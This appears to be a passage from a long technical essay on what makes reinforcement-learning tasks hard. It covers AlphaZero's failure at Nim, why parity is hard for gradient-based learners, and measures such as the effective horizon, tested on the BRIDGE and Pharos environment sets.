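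Larger boards were harder within Nim, just as in Hex. But Go has about 10^164 times as many positions as seven-heap Nim. The program also had plenty of experience with the smaller Nim boards. If each training iteration used 100 games, as the study's description suggests, then 500 iterations at about ten moves per game would produce about 500,000 positions on the five-heap board, an average of 130 per state, whereas AlphaZero trained on an extremely small fraction of the positions in chess.

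### Is the network or the training to blame?

Zhou and Riis ran two controlled experiments on the five-heap board. In the first, they replaced both networks with lookup tables and left the rest of the training unchanged. The tabular learner reached about 80% accuracy, and its policy was about twice as accurate as the policy network's, so self-play and search were producing useful training data that the network failed to learn from.

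But the table predicted the winner only about as well as the other learner. Zhou and Riis take this to mean that values are easier to generalise than moves. The comparison can't really show that, because always giving the same answer scores 90%.

For the second experiment, they changed who could take from which heap. One player owns the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, the other owns the heaps of 3 and 7, and a player with nothing left to take loses. Players now do best by taking one counter at a time, and the player with more counters has the advantage. The board, the network and the search stayed the same. Within ten iterations, the program had learned the right strategy. In one mid-game position, it assigned a 93% probability to taking a single counter.

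This rules out a simple bug. It also rules out the number of board positions as the explanation, since the heaps are the same. It is weaker evidence that odd-and-even counting causes the failure, because the same sort of move is best in every position of the new game, which makes it easier in several ways at once. A variant with a complicated strategy that doesn't involve such counting would have been a better test.

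### Why parity gives no partial signal

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones, and each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of one column. Suppose a lamp has nine switches, each set up or down at random, and lights when an odd number of them are up. Someone who sees only eight switches can do no better than guess whether the lamp is lit, because the ninth is equally likely to make the count odd or even.

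Suppose instead that the lamp lights when at least five of the nine switches are up. There are still 2^9 = 512 possible settings, but someone who sees only one switch can now predict the lamp correctly 64% of the time, and someone who sees eight can do so 86% of the time. A learner can therefore start with a rule based on a few switches and improve it, whereas with parity any rule that ignores even one switch is right only 50% of the time.

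Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which estimates whether slightly increasing each of the network's weights would raise or lower its error, then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) studied a problem equivalent to predicting whether a lamp is on when that depends on whether an odd or even number of switches in an unknown subset are on. They proved that the adjustments barely depend on which subset it is. The variance of the gradient across the possible subsets is at most a constant divided by 2^d, where d is the total number of switches. With 30 switches, 2^d is about a billion. In their experiment, a network with one hidden layer did no better than guessing when there were around 30 switches.

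The puzzle is easy for a different algorithm. Call a switch's entry 1 if it affects the lamp and 0 if it doesn't. Every example then gives an equation about those entries in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three switches, suppose the lamp is on when switches 1 and 2 are up, on when 2 and 3 are up, and off when all three are up:

s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, which means the lamp depends on switches 1 and 3. This is Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, and it needs about as many clean examples as there are switches. For 30 switches, which have a billion possible settings, about 32 random examples are enough on average.

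Barak, Edelman and colleagues note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that even a very small share of wrong labels is thought to make parity computationally hard to learn, even when it involves only a few of the bits. Self-play produces many wrong labels. AlphaZero labels every position in a game according to who eventually won, and early in training both sides play almost at random, so it often labels a winning position as lost. Zhou and Riis studied wrong labels in isolation in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023). They report that with a modest rate of wrong labels, a network does no better than guessing on bit strings of moderate length.

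In chess or Go, AlphaZero's value network can learn from the first noisy games because some advantages, such as an extra queen in chess, help even a poor player. What it learns improves the search, which gives the policy network better moves to imitate and makes the next games more informative. In Nim, a network that has learned part of the rule may be no better at judging a large board than one that has learned none of it. The search then has no useful evaluations to work from, so it helps only near the end of the game, where it can examine every continuation.

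### Difficulty depends on the learner as well as the task

The theorem about gradients doesn't fully explain the results in Nim, because it concerns an unknown subset of bits, whereas in Nim every heap counts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that parity over all the bits is learnable with a suitable LSTM, a type of network that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running memory, which is why Zhou and Riis chose one. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) also points out that proving gradients carry little information doesn't prove that gradient descent can never learn parity. The right algorithm can reconstruct the rule from the gradients.

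Shoshani and Shamir (2025) report in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that parity over all the bits is no easier for gradient methods in practice. They also point out that any hardness result for learning one fixed rule has to specify the algorithm and the model, because otherwise a learner could start out with the answer.

Small details of the learner can determine whether it succeeds, even when the task and the number of possible inputs stay the same. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) shows that a two-layer network perfectly learns parities involving almost all of the bits if its initial weights are randomly +1 or −1. The paper also proves that a closely related form of gradient training fails if the initial weights are drawn from a bell curve instead.

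A network can play Nim well without being large or exotic. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network whose weights come directly from the nim-sum rule, with no training. On three heaps of up to seven counters, it is correct in all 512 states and never loses from the 448 winning ones. At least on a small board, a network can easily represent the strategy, and the hard part is learning it from examples.

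### A million times more states, almost no extra difficulty

A task can also have an enormous number of states and still be easy. If 20 lights sit beside the five-heap Nim board, each switching on or off at random without affecting the game, their 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible patterns raise the number of states from 3,840 to about 4 billion. A tabular learner treats the same heaps under a different pattern as a new state, so half a million positions, which covered the original board 130 times over, would now cover about 0.01% of the states. A learner that ignores the lights still faces the original game with 3,840 states.

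Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that a learner can discover which attributes to ignore at very little cost. Suppose there are n on-off attributes and the right answer is "yes" whenever at least one of k relevant attributes is on. Littlestone's algorithm, Winnow, gives every attribute a weight of 1 and answers "yes" when the weights of those that are on add up to more than n/2. If it wrongly answers "no", it doubles the weights of the attributes that were on. If it wrongly answers "yes", it sets them to zero, which can eliminate many irrelevant attributes at once. Winnow makes at most

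2k × log₂(n) + 2

mistakes. With 12 attributes, three of them relevant, that is 23 mistakes. Adding 20 irrelevant lights multiplies the number of states by a million and raises the limit to 32.

Winnow copes so well with irrelevant attributes because each relevant one correlates with the answer on its own. Parity removes that correlation, and irrelevant attributes then hamper some learners much more. Suppose a lamp is lit when an odd number of three particular switches are on, and those three are among ten switches. Adding 20 switches that do nothing raises the number of possible trios from 120 to 4,060. Each example rules out about half of the remaining trios, so an ideal learner needs about 12 examples instead of seven. Barak and colleagues found that ordinary neural networks can learn such small parities in a number of steps that grows roughly like n^k, where n is the number of switches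 and k is the number that matter. By that rule, the 20 extra switches multiply the training time by about 3^3 = 27. They multiply the number of entries in a table of all switch settings by about a million, but the number of examples an ideal learner needs by less than two.

### Would a bigger program have learned Nim?

Zhou and Riis's setup may explain why AlphaZero's method struggled with Nim in their experiments. They used one LSTM layer of 128 units and searched 50 to 100 positions per move on eight processors, while AlphaZero used a far larger network, 800 simulations per move and thousands of TPUs. Zhou and Riis also represented each heap as a row of ones and zeros, one per counter, so the network had to learn to derive the heap's binary digits. An LSTM also reads the heaps in order, though their order doesn't matter in Nim. Zhou and Riis tried adding layers, but this often destabilised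 training. They write that they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero's method can't master Nim, and they leave other network designs for later work.

They also tested a much stronger program, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, on a chess position built to imitate a small game of Nim. Its policy network gave 50.4% of its probability to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. This large, well-trained network had the same weakness, but the problem was small enough that the search corrected the error after looking at only a few positions.

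*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) supports the view that feedback is the bottleneck. The researchers trained AlphaZero's method on Chomp, another impartial game. Players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left corner loses. On a 10×10 board, which has about 185,000 positions, the program found a winning reply at every opportunity in the traced games. On a 9×10 board, it got the first move wrong in all 60 games and only 61% of its moves were correct, although this board has only about 92,000 positions.

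The likely reason is that a square board has a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other line. Mathematicians know of no comparable rule for rectangles in general.

Kong and colleagues then added a training signal from an exact solver, which labels the best moves in some positions, without changing the self-play or search. The number of flawless games rose from zero to all 60 on a 10×11 board. On the smaller 9×10 board, which was again harder, it reached 34 of 60.

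### Ways around the parity problem

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) describes three designs that would make Nim easier for a network. In the most successful experiment, the network receives the previous position as well as the current one. A player who has just made the nim-sum zero then only needs to cancel the opponent's change, not recalculate the sum. Suppose the heaps are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the opponent cuts the 7 to 4. The XOR of 7 and 4 is 3, so the player needs to change a heap so that the XOR of its old and new sizes is also 3. Removing the heap of 3 does this and leaves 1, 5 and 4, which have a nim-sum of zero.

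Riis trained networks on a million such situations with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, holding back a fifth of them for validation and testing. The network given only the current position chose a correct move about 8% of the time, while the one given both positions ended above 99.9%. This board has 16^20, or about 10^24, possible positions, so the second network succeeded on a far larger game than the one on which self-play failed.

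The network had a lot of help, though, because Riis labelled every example with all the correct moves. The previous position also always had a nim-sum of zero, so the network never had to take over from an arbitrary position. When Kong and colleagues gave their Chomp program several recent positions and trained it through self-play, it did no better than before.

The second design uses several simple policies, each of which plays a game to the end. Whether the first player wins under each policy gives one piece of information about the nim-sum, and four policies are enough to determine it for heaps of up to 15. Riis worked out these policies by hand and trained a network to imitate them. The network classified all 2,000 test positions correctly as winning or losing, although two of its four policies gave the intended result only about 74% of the time.

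The third design reads the heaps one by one and updates a running nim-sum. Riis gave computer-checked proofs that this works but did not train it. Nobody has yet shown that self-play would discover any of the three designs. Riis also proved that a narrow class of shallow networks, given only the current position, can't play Nim perfectly on boards of every size. That class excludes ordinary neural networks, including those in the experiments.

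### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two kinds of mastery. A champion gets the best achievable result against any opponent from the game's standard starting position. An expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. These correspond closely to weak and strong solutions of a game.

Becoming an expert can be much harder than becoming a champion. Suppose a Nim board has one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by removing the heap of two, because every later move takes a single counter and no choice affects the result. A program therefore needs to learn only one move to become a champion, although the board has 3 × 2^100, or about 4 × 10^30, states. To be an expert, it must also choose correctly when the heap of two remains and any number of the single counters have gone. It should then take two counters if an even number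 of single counters remain and one if an odd number remain, so it has to compute the parity of 100 bits.

Strong Go programs show a similar gap. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the source of KataGo's GPU-day figures above, describes a program trained only to exploit KataGo's mistakes. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. In its best-known attack, the program lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the program's stones, then captures the ring. KataGo doesn't recognise the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts learned to use the same attack without a computer's help, and KataGo remained vulnerable after further training against such attacks. Zhou and Riis also cite work by Lan and colleagues, who misled KataGo by altering positions in ways that left the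 best move unchanged.

The adversary's games start from an empty board, so KataGo doesn't meet even the strict definition of a champion. It reliably beats opponents who play roughly as it does, which is what ratings from self-play or from matches between similar programs measure. In seven-heap Nim, too, the program's rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 iterations while its value network did no better than chance. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), a statement on the Nim study, says that the results don't diminish what self-play achieved in chess and Go. But the compute figures for those games show how much it took to beat strong, conventional opponents. Playing correctly in every legal position could take far more compute, and no one has measured how much.

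## Which properties of an environment do predict how much data a learner needs?

The best predictor so far is how quickly random play reveals which actions are good. If a few random attempts after each possible action show which is best, standard algorithms usually learn the task with little data, even when it has millions of states. In tests on 155 small environments whose states could all be listed, this measure predicted how much data was needed far better than the number of states did. It was less accurate in a later study of other environments, and nobody can calculate it for a task as large as chess.

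### What theory guarantees

Suppose an environment offers A actions at every step, lasts T steps and involves no chance, and that only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward. It works like a combination lock. There are A^T sequences, and a wrong one gives no hint about the right one, so a learner has to try about half of them to have an even chance of success. Each attempt takes T steps, so the total is about

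T × A^T / 2 steps.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that, in a deterministic environment with A actions and episodes of T steps, a learner needs about T × A^T / 2 steps in the worst case. Trying action sequences in random order solves any such environment within that many steps with probability at least 1/2, and for every algorithm there is some environment that takes as many, to within one attempt. With 3 actions and episodes of 50 steps, that is about 1.8 × 10^25 steps. A^T is the number of possible action sequences, the same quantity as the b^d that measures the size of a game tree.

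In most environments, many sequences of actions lead to the same state, and a learner that recognises states can save a lot of work. The algorithm R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, starts by treating every untried action as if it paid the highest possible reward. It then plans the best episode according to what it has recorded so far. Either that plan really is optimal, or it leads to an action that R-MAX has never tried in that state, and R-MAX records what happens. With S states there are S × A combinations of state and action, so R-MAX needs at most that many episodes, or

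S × A × T steps.

The number of states appears directly in this bound, but the bound is for a tabular learner that knows the highest possible reward and deliberately seeks out what it hasn't tried. The algorithms researchers use most explore largely at random and use neural networks instead of tables.

Two other measures are closer to what such algorithms do. The covering length, L, is the number of episodes of random play needed for a 50% chance of trying every action in every state, and it gives a bound of T × L steps. The effective planning window, W, is the number of steps a learner must look ahead to act optimally while ignoring all later rewards, and it gives a bound of T² × A^W steps.

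### 155 environments with every state listed

Calculating these bounds for a real video game requires a complete list of its states, which hardly anyone had. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic environments. It contains 67 versions of Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a collection of video games with computer-generated levels) and 33 MiniGrid mazes. Their program tried every action in every state it could reach and recorded the reward and the next state. The environments have from tens to tens of millions of states, 3 to 18 actions, and episodes of 10 to 200 steps.

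Most games were cut short, and versions with more than 100 million states were left out, to keep the lists manageable. An action in most of the Atari games lasts half a second, so a 50-step episode covers 25 seconds of play.

They then trained two standard algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and DQN, on each environment for up to 5 million steps. PPO makes small changes to its policy, making actions more probable if they turned out better than expected. DQN is the algorithm from the Atari experiments described earlier. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 environments and DQN in 117.

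The full tables of states also made it possible to calculate the average reward from taking each action and then playing at random until the end. In 104 of the 155 environments, always choosing the action with the highest such average was optimal. PPO succeeded in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

Random play is usually terrible, but it can still identify the best action because it only has to rank the actions correctly. In chess, a player who has just won a queen will win more often than one who has just lost a queen, even if both sides play randomly from then on.

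### GORP and the effective horizon

This finding suggested a very simple learning algorithm, which Laidlaw and colleagues call GORP, for "greedy over random policy". It has two settings: k, the number of steps it searches exhaustively, and m, the number of random episodes it plays to evaluate each possibility. It builds a plan one action at a time:

1. List every sequence of k actions. There are A^k of them.
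2. For each sequence, play m episodes that start with the sequence and continue at random. Average the total rewards.
3. Take the sequence with the highest average, keep its first action and discard the rest.
4. Replay the actions kept so far, and repeat the process for the next step until the plan covers all T steps.

GORP goes through T rounds, and each round takes A^k × m episodes of T steps. The total is T² × A^k × m steps, which is the same as

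T² × A^(k + log_A m).

The exponent now does the job that T does in the worst case. For each k, let m_k be the smallest number of random episodes that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, or infinity if no number is enough. The effective horizon is

H = the minimum over k of (k + log_A m_k).

For example, suppose there are three actions, and GORP needs 27 random episodes per action when it searches one step ahead. The sum is then 1 + log₃ 27 = 4. If it needs only three random episodes when it searches two steps ahead, the sum is 2 + log₃ 3 = 3. If no other k gives a lower sum, H is 3, and a 50-step task takes 50² × 3³ = 67,500 steps.

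In the combination lock, H is about T, the length of the episode. After the right first action, random play completes the sequence with a probability of only 1 in A^(T−1). GORP therefore needs about A^(T−1) random episodes to get one success, so H is about 1 + (T − 1) = T.

If every correct action immediately earns one point and a mistake ends all further rewards, a correct first action earns at least one point and a wrong one earns nothing. A single random episode per action can distinguish the correct action from the wrong ones, so H is 1. With 3 actions and 50 steps, GORP needs 7,500 steps. Yet if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the environment has about 10^24 states, and the S × A × T bound is more steps than any learner could take.

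Delaying all those points until the end of the episode leaves H at 1, because GORP only uses the total. But the planning window rises from 1 to T, because a shorter window would miss the points. So a late reward doesn't necessarily make a task hard. The combination lock is hard because random play almost never earns anything.

Freeway, an Atari game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road, falls between these extremes. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that H is at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps, which would mean up to about 180 million steps of training. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. A more careful calculation gives an H of 8.1 and a prediction of about 18 million steps, compared with 10^25 in the worst case.

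"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" also proves that the number of steps can grow exponentially with H for any algorithm, not just GORP. For each algorithm, some environments with effective horizon H require a number of steps proportional to A^H.

### How well each measure ranked the environments

The table compares each measure with the number of steps PPO needed. Rank correlation covers only the environments PPO solved. A value of 1 means that the measure ranks them in the same order as the steps PPO needed, and 0 means there is no relation. The typical error is the median factor by which the prediction was too high or too low. AUROC covers all 155 environments. It is the probability that a measure gives a higher prediction for a randomly chosen environment that PPO failed to solve than for one that it solved, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

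| Measure | Predicted steps | Rank correlation | Typical error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | T·A^T/2 | 0.24 | 7.2 × 10^10 | 0.57 |
| Number of states | S·A·T | 0.26 | 20 | 0.68 |
| Covering length | T·L | 0.35 | 6.3 × 10^6 | 0.78 |
| Planning window | T²·A^W | 0.69 | 1.1 × 10^5 | 0.78 |
| Effective horizon | T²·A^H | 0.81 | 31 | 0.92 |
| Steps DQN needed | – | 0.77 | 2.3 | 0.84 |

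The effective horizon ranks the environments about as well as training another algorithm on them. It also does well for DQN, with a rank correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.31 for S·A·T.

S·A·T has the smallest typical error of the five bounds but ranks environments hardly better than the worst-case bound does. A bound can have a small error simply because its values happen to fall in the right range. Training stopped at 5 million steps, so a guess of 250,000 steps for every environment could never be more than 20 times too low, but it would not rank the environments at all.

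The two measures can give very different estimates of difficulty. One level of the Procgen game Jumper has about 829,000 states and an effective horizon of at most 1.3, while one level of Fruitbot has 379 states and an upper bound of 24.1 on its effective horizon. Both have nine actions. S·A·T is about a thousand times larger for the Jumper level, but GORP would need only about 7,000 steps to solve it. The upper bound on GORP's steps for the Fruitbot level is over 10^26.

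With the best possible cut-off, the effective horizon correctly predicts whether PPO will solve an environment 86% of the time, compared with 67% for S·A·T. Always predicting success would be right 61% of the time, so the number of states improves the prediction only a little.

These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the effective horizon predicts the amount of data a learner needs. The pattern behind it was found in the same 155 environments that were then used to test it. The environments are also not independent, since Breakout and Freeway each appear eight times with different episode lengths.

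Laidlaw and colleagues also tested reward shaping, which changes the rewards but not the states. They made 77 versions of the MiniGrid mazes with small extra rewards for things like picking up a key, opening a door or moving towards the goal. Shaping doesn't change S·A·T, so S·A·T can't predict any effect. For the effective horizon, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in data needed was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For the planning window, it was lower for PPO (0.20) but higher for DQN (0.70).

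The researchers regard this as a success, but the effective horizon predicted the size of the change poorly. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. Predicting no change would have given errors of only 1.3 and 1.9.

H also depends on the policy that the learner starts with. GORP can replace random play with any other policy, such as one trained on human games. The researchers replaced it in 82 environments and report that the new values of H predicted how much PPO would benefit from starting with the same policy. The covering length, the only other measure in the table that depends on the starting policy, predicted this benefit very badly.

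### What the effective horizon leaves out

GORP works out the action for each step separately, so it can't use what it learned in one part of an episode in another. In a 15-second version of Pong, it took over 80 million steps to find an optimal policy, while PPO and DQN each took fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to hit the ball once and then reused the skill in later rallies. The effective horizon predicted a need for about 5 billion steps. (That is the figure in the paper's text. The bound on H in its list of environments implies over 10^14.)

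This is a serious gap, because AlphaZero's success in chess and Go depended on generalisation. BRIDGE may understate the problem, because in a deterministic environment with a fixed start, a learner can succeed by memorising one list of actions without using any input from the screen.

The short episodes are another reason for caution. Nobody can list the states of a full-length Atari game, so the researchers compared GORP itself with PPO and DQN on seven full-length games, with episodes of up to 27,000 steps. GORP scored higher than both in two games and higher than one in three more. These results suggest random play remains informative over long episodes, but these games were also deterministic.

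### Adding chance

Most real tasks involve some chance, so a fixed list of actions isn't enough. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made all 155 BRIDGE environments unpredictable by adding a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. In more than half of them, always choosing the action with the highest value under random play still achieved at least 95% of the best possible result. But GORP, which learns a fixed list of actions, solved only 26.

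The new algorithm, SQIRL, keeps the basic idea but uses a neural network. It plays random episodes and trains the network to predict the total reward that follows each action in each state. It can then improve these predictions a few times by assuming the player will choose the best next action instead of a random one. It uses the predictions to fix its policy for the current step, then moves on to the next.

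SQIRL solved 69 environments, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. The number of steps it needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's, while the correlation between PPO and DQN was 0.48. On six full-length Atari games, SQIRL scored higher than both PPO and DQN in three and lower than both in two.

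This is good evidence that PPO and DQN succeed for much the same reason as SQIRL, but it doesn't test a number calculated in advance. The researchers also tuned k and m separately for each environment, looking for the smallest m that worked, and SQIRL's step counts don't include the steps used in that search.

For environments with chance, they define the effective horizon as

the minimum over k of (k + log_A(1/Δ²)),

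where Δ is the smallest gap in any state between the predicted reward of the best action and that of the next best. The square is there because it takes about 1/Δ² random episodes to tell apart two averages that differ by Δ. Halving the gap quadruples the data.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of steps SQIRL needs grows with A^H times a measure of how complicated the learner's predictions can be. This measure is proportional to the number of states for a tabular learner, but for a learner that predicts from a small set of features, it is the number of features, however many states there are. For large neural networks, the measure can be enormous, so the theorem doesn't explain why they often need so little data.

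### Other measures of difficulty

In *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, Conserva and Rauber (2022) distinguish between the difficulty of reaching every state and the difficulty of working out the best policy from the data collected. They argue that most existing measures capture only one of these.

The diameter measures how hard it is to get around an environment. For any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average, and the diameter is the largest of these averages. It doesn't depend on the rewards, so a maze has the same diameter whether or not it gives small rewards along the way as hints.

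The environmental value norm measures how much the value of the next state can vary by chance after a given action. It is the largest standard deviation of that value across all states and actions. The norm is always zero in a deterministic environment, so by this measure all the original BRIDGE environments and a combination lock with a billion settings would be equally easy.

Another option is to measure how much reward each wrong action loses, assuming perfect play afterwards, and add up the reciprocals of these losses. Small losses make the total large, because a learner needs a lot of data to identify the best action when another is almost as good. But when the losses are small, the learner can also do nearly as well as possible without identifying the best action, so a task with a high total may be easy in practice.

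Conserva and Rauber compared all three measures with the reward that a well-tuned tabular learner lost while learning in simple grid mazes. As the mazes grew, its losses rose proportionally faster than the number of states. The diameter and the sum of reciprocals rose roughly in proportion to the number of states, and the value norm rose more slowly. When they made the learner's actions fail more often, the diameter rose sharply, faster than the losses did, while the value norm fell. In a separate test of four neural-network learners, the diameter had more effect than the value norm on DQN but less on the other three. Even a good measure of the environment may therefore rank tasks correctly for one learner and not for another.

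*Bad-Policy Density*, by Abel, Allen and colleagues (2021), proposes measuring difficulty as the share of all deterministic policies that score no more than a chosen threshold. This measure doesn't single out any particular obstacle. For example, suppose a player in a ten-cell corridor can go left or right in each cell and earns a reward only by going right in every one. Only one of the 2^10 = 1,024 policies works, so the density is 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%.

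A learner that simply tested policies at random would need about 3,070 attempts for a 95% chance of finding the right one. That number follows from the density alone, so any other environment with the same density would take as many attempts, regardless of its states or actions. (The formula in the paper uses the share of good policies where this argument calls for the share of bad ones.)

Real learners don't search like this, though. If the corridor paid a small reward for each step to the right, most algorithms would learn it much faster, but there would still be only one perfect policy in 1,024. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and the somewhat arbitrary choice of threshold. They prove that calculating the density exactly is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect to find an efficient method. Estimating it from a sample of policies is easy, but the estimate is uninformative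 if only one policy in a billion is good, because the sample will almost certainly contain none.

### The same task in pictures and in numbers

All these measures describe the environment, but a learner receives only observations of it. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) investigated how much this matters. Their software, Pharos, can present the same environment either as an image or as a list of numbers that fully describes the state. They trained DQN on both versions of many environments from four families. Two families were grid worlds with fewer than 100 states, and the other two were variants of Freeway and Breakout with millions of states.

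DQN lost more reward with images than with lists of numbers in the simplest grid worlds, but the reverse was true in Freeway and Breakout. The rules, rewards and number of states were the same in both versions of each environment, so none of the measures above could have predicted a difference. The choice of input made a similar difference in Nim.

The researchers then tried to predict DQN's losses from the effective horizon, the diameter, the sum of reciprocals, the family of environment and the type of observation. A single formula for all the environments explained only 9% of the variation. Separate formulas for each type of observation explained 60% for lists of numbers and 30% for images. Formulas fitted to each family explained between 42% and 96%, but different measures mattered in each family. In Freeway, only the type of observation was statistically significant.

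The 9% figure makes the measures look worse than they are, because the single formula gives images the same advantage or disadvantage in every environment, although the experiments showed that the effect of using images reverses between small and large environments. The 30% for images is harder to dismiss, because that formula covers only one type of observation. BRIDGE ranked environments by the number of steps needed to find an optimal policy, while Pharos measured the reward lost during a fixed amount of training, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But Pharos is the more independent test of the effective horizon, which did much worse in it.

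Conserva and colleagues also found no measure they could use in the theory of learning with neural networks or other function approximators. One of these measures, the eluder dimension, is roughly the length of the longest series of examples in which each one gives the learner new information. It can be exponentially large even for a shallow neural network, so by this measure almost every environment of interest would seem impossibly hard.

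### Can anyone calculate these measures before training?

The worst-case bound needs only the number of actions and steps, and researchers can often estimate the number of states from the rules. The measures that predict better need far more information. Calculating the effective horizon takes a full table of states, actions and rewards, and anyone who has that table can calculate the optimal policy without training. Running GORP doesn't require a table but is itself a form of training. The effective horizon is therefore mainly useful for explaining why learning was easy or hard.

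Two measures work without a table. To compute policy information capacity (PIC), researchers run many neural networks with random weights and measure how strongly the weights determine the score. If the weights matter a lot, the task should be easy, because changing them clearly affects the score. A related metric, POIC, measures how strongly the weights determine whether the network behaves optimally.

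Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) tested both in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, using simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. One arm was short with one joint, another was longer with one joint, and the third had two joints and the same total length as the second. Each arm had a version with dense rewards for getting closer to the target and one with sparse rewards that depended only on whether the arm had reached it. Control theory suggests that the two-joint arm is the hardest, and training a standard algorithm confirmed this. With sparse rewards, the algorithm could not learn to control that arm without an additional technique.

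A higher PIC is supposed to mean an easier task. With dense rewards, PIC ranked the three arms in reverse, at 4.01 for the short arm, 4.15 for the longer one and 4.20 for the arm with two joints. With sparse rewards, it ranked them correctly. POIC wrongly rated the arm with two joints as easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones.

Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that random networks are almost never close to a good policy, so their scores are weak evidence of what training would find. The way they estimated PIC may also have contributed to its errors. Each network played 500 episodes, but the calculation sorts the scores into 100,000 bins. With dense rewards, most of a network's scores probably fall into separate bins, which makes it hard to estimate how much they vary. With sparse rewards, where PIC got the order right, an episode of 50 steps has at most 51 possible scores, so this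 problem doesn't arise.

These measures also take many environment steps to compute. Running 10,000 networks for 500 episodes each, with up to 50 steps per episode, takes as many as 250 million steps, or 50 times the limit for training PPO on a BRIDGE environment.

For tasks in which the only reward is for reaching a goal, there is a simpler quantity that researchers can sometimes measure in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in such tasks

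H ≤ 1 + log_A(ln(2T) / p),

where p is the lowest probability that random play will reach the goal after any action from which it is still reachable. In an empty MiniGrid maze with 3 actions and 100 steps, p is about 1/729, so H is at most 8.5. (A more careful calculation gives 1.6.) Finding the lowest probability again takes a full table, but playing random episodes from the start gives a rough idea of how often luck is enough. This works only if luck is enough reasonably often. If random play reaches the goal once in a billion episodes, it takes about a billion episodes to find that out.

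## How much harder does a longer task get?

Doubling the length of a task can double the training it needs or multiply that training by billions, depending mostly on whether the learner gets any reward before it has mastered the task.

After receiving a reward, the learner has to work out which of its earlier actions earned it. Researchers call this credit assignment, and in a controlled experiment the data it required grew linearly with the length of the task. The learner also has to find a reward in the first place, which is the problem of exploration. If it earns a reward only after a long series of correct actions, the number of attempts it needs to find one can grow exponentially with the length of the series.

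Suppose a game has ten stages, and random play has a 1-in-10 chance of getting through each one. A learner that earns a point for every stage, and repeats whatever worked before, needs about ten attempts per stage, or 100 in total. If it earns a point only for finishing the game, it needs about 10^10 attempts to earn its first point. With 20 stages, it needs about 200 attempts if it earns a point for every stage, and about 10^20 if it earns one only for finishing.

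### Spreading credit over 256 steps

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) measured how much credit assignment alone adds to the difficulty of learning in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They also wanted to compare very different tasks, but game scores are a poor basis for that. In the Procgen game StarPilot, for example, a player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points, but not much more to score 15 or 20, so a jump in the score may reflect a small improvement in play.

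They solved this by replacing the score with what they call intrinsic performance, the least training compute needed to reach that score with a model of any size in the same family. If averaging 10 points takes at least 10^15 FLOP, then every policy that averages 10 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^15. This made the learning curves regular. In every domain they tested, intrinsic performance followed a power law in model size and the number of interactions, apart from an early period of training.

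For the experiment on length, they used a deliberately trivial task. At each step the learner sees a random handwritten digit, names it, and earns 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nothing it does affects which digit comes next. The researchers then made the task artificially longer by having the training algorithm credit each action with later rewards as well as its own. A reward k steps later counts with weight γ^k, where

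γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1).

With h = 1, γ is zero and each answer gets credit only for its own reward. With h = 256, γ is about 0.992, so each answer also gets partial credit for hundreds of later rewards that it did not affect.

Those later rewards are pure noise, and it is possible to work out how much they add. Suppose each reward has variance v. The variances of independent quantities add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight, so the noise is

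v × (γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + ...) = v × γ² / (1 − γ²) = (v/4) × (h + 1/h − 2).

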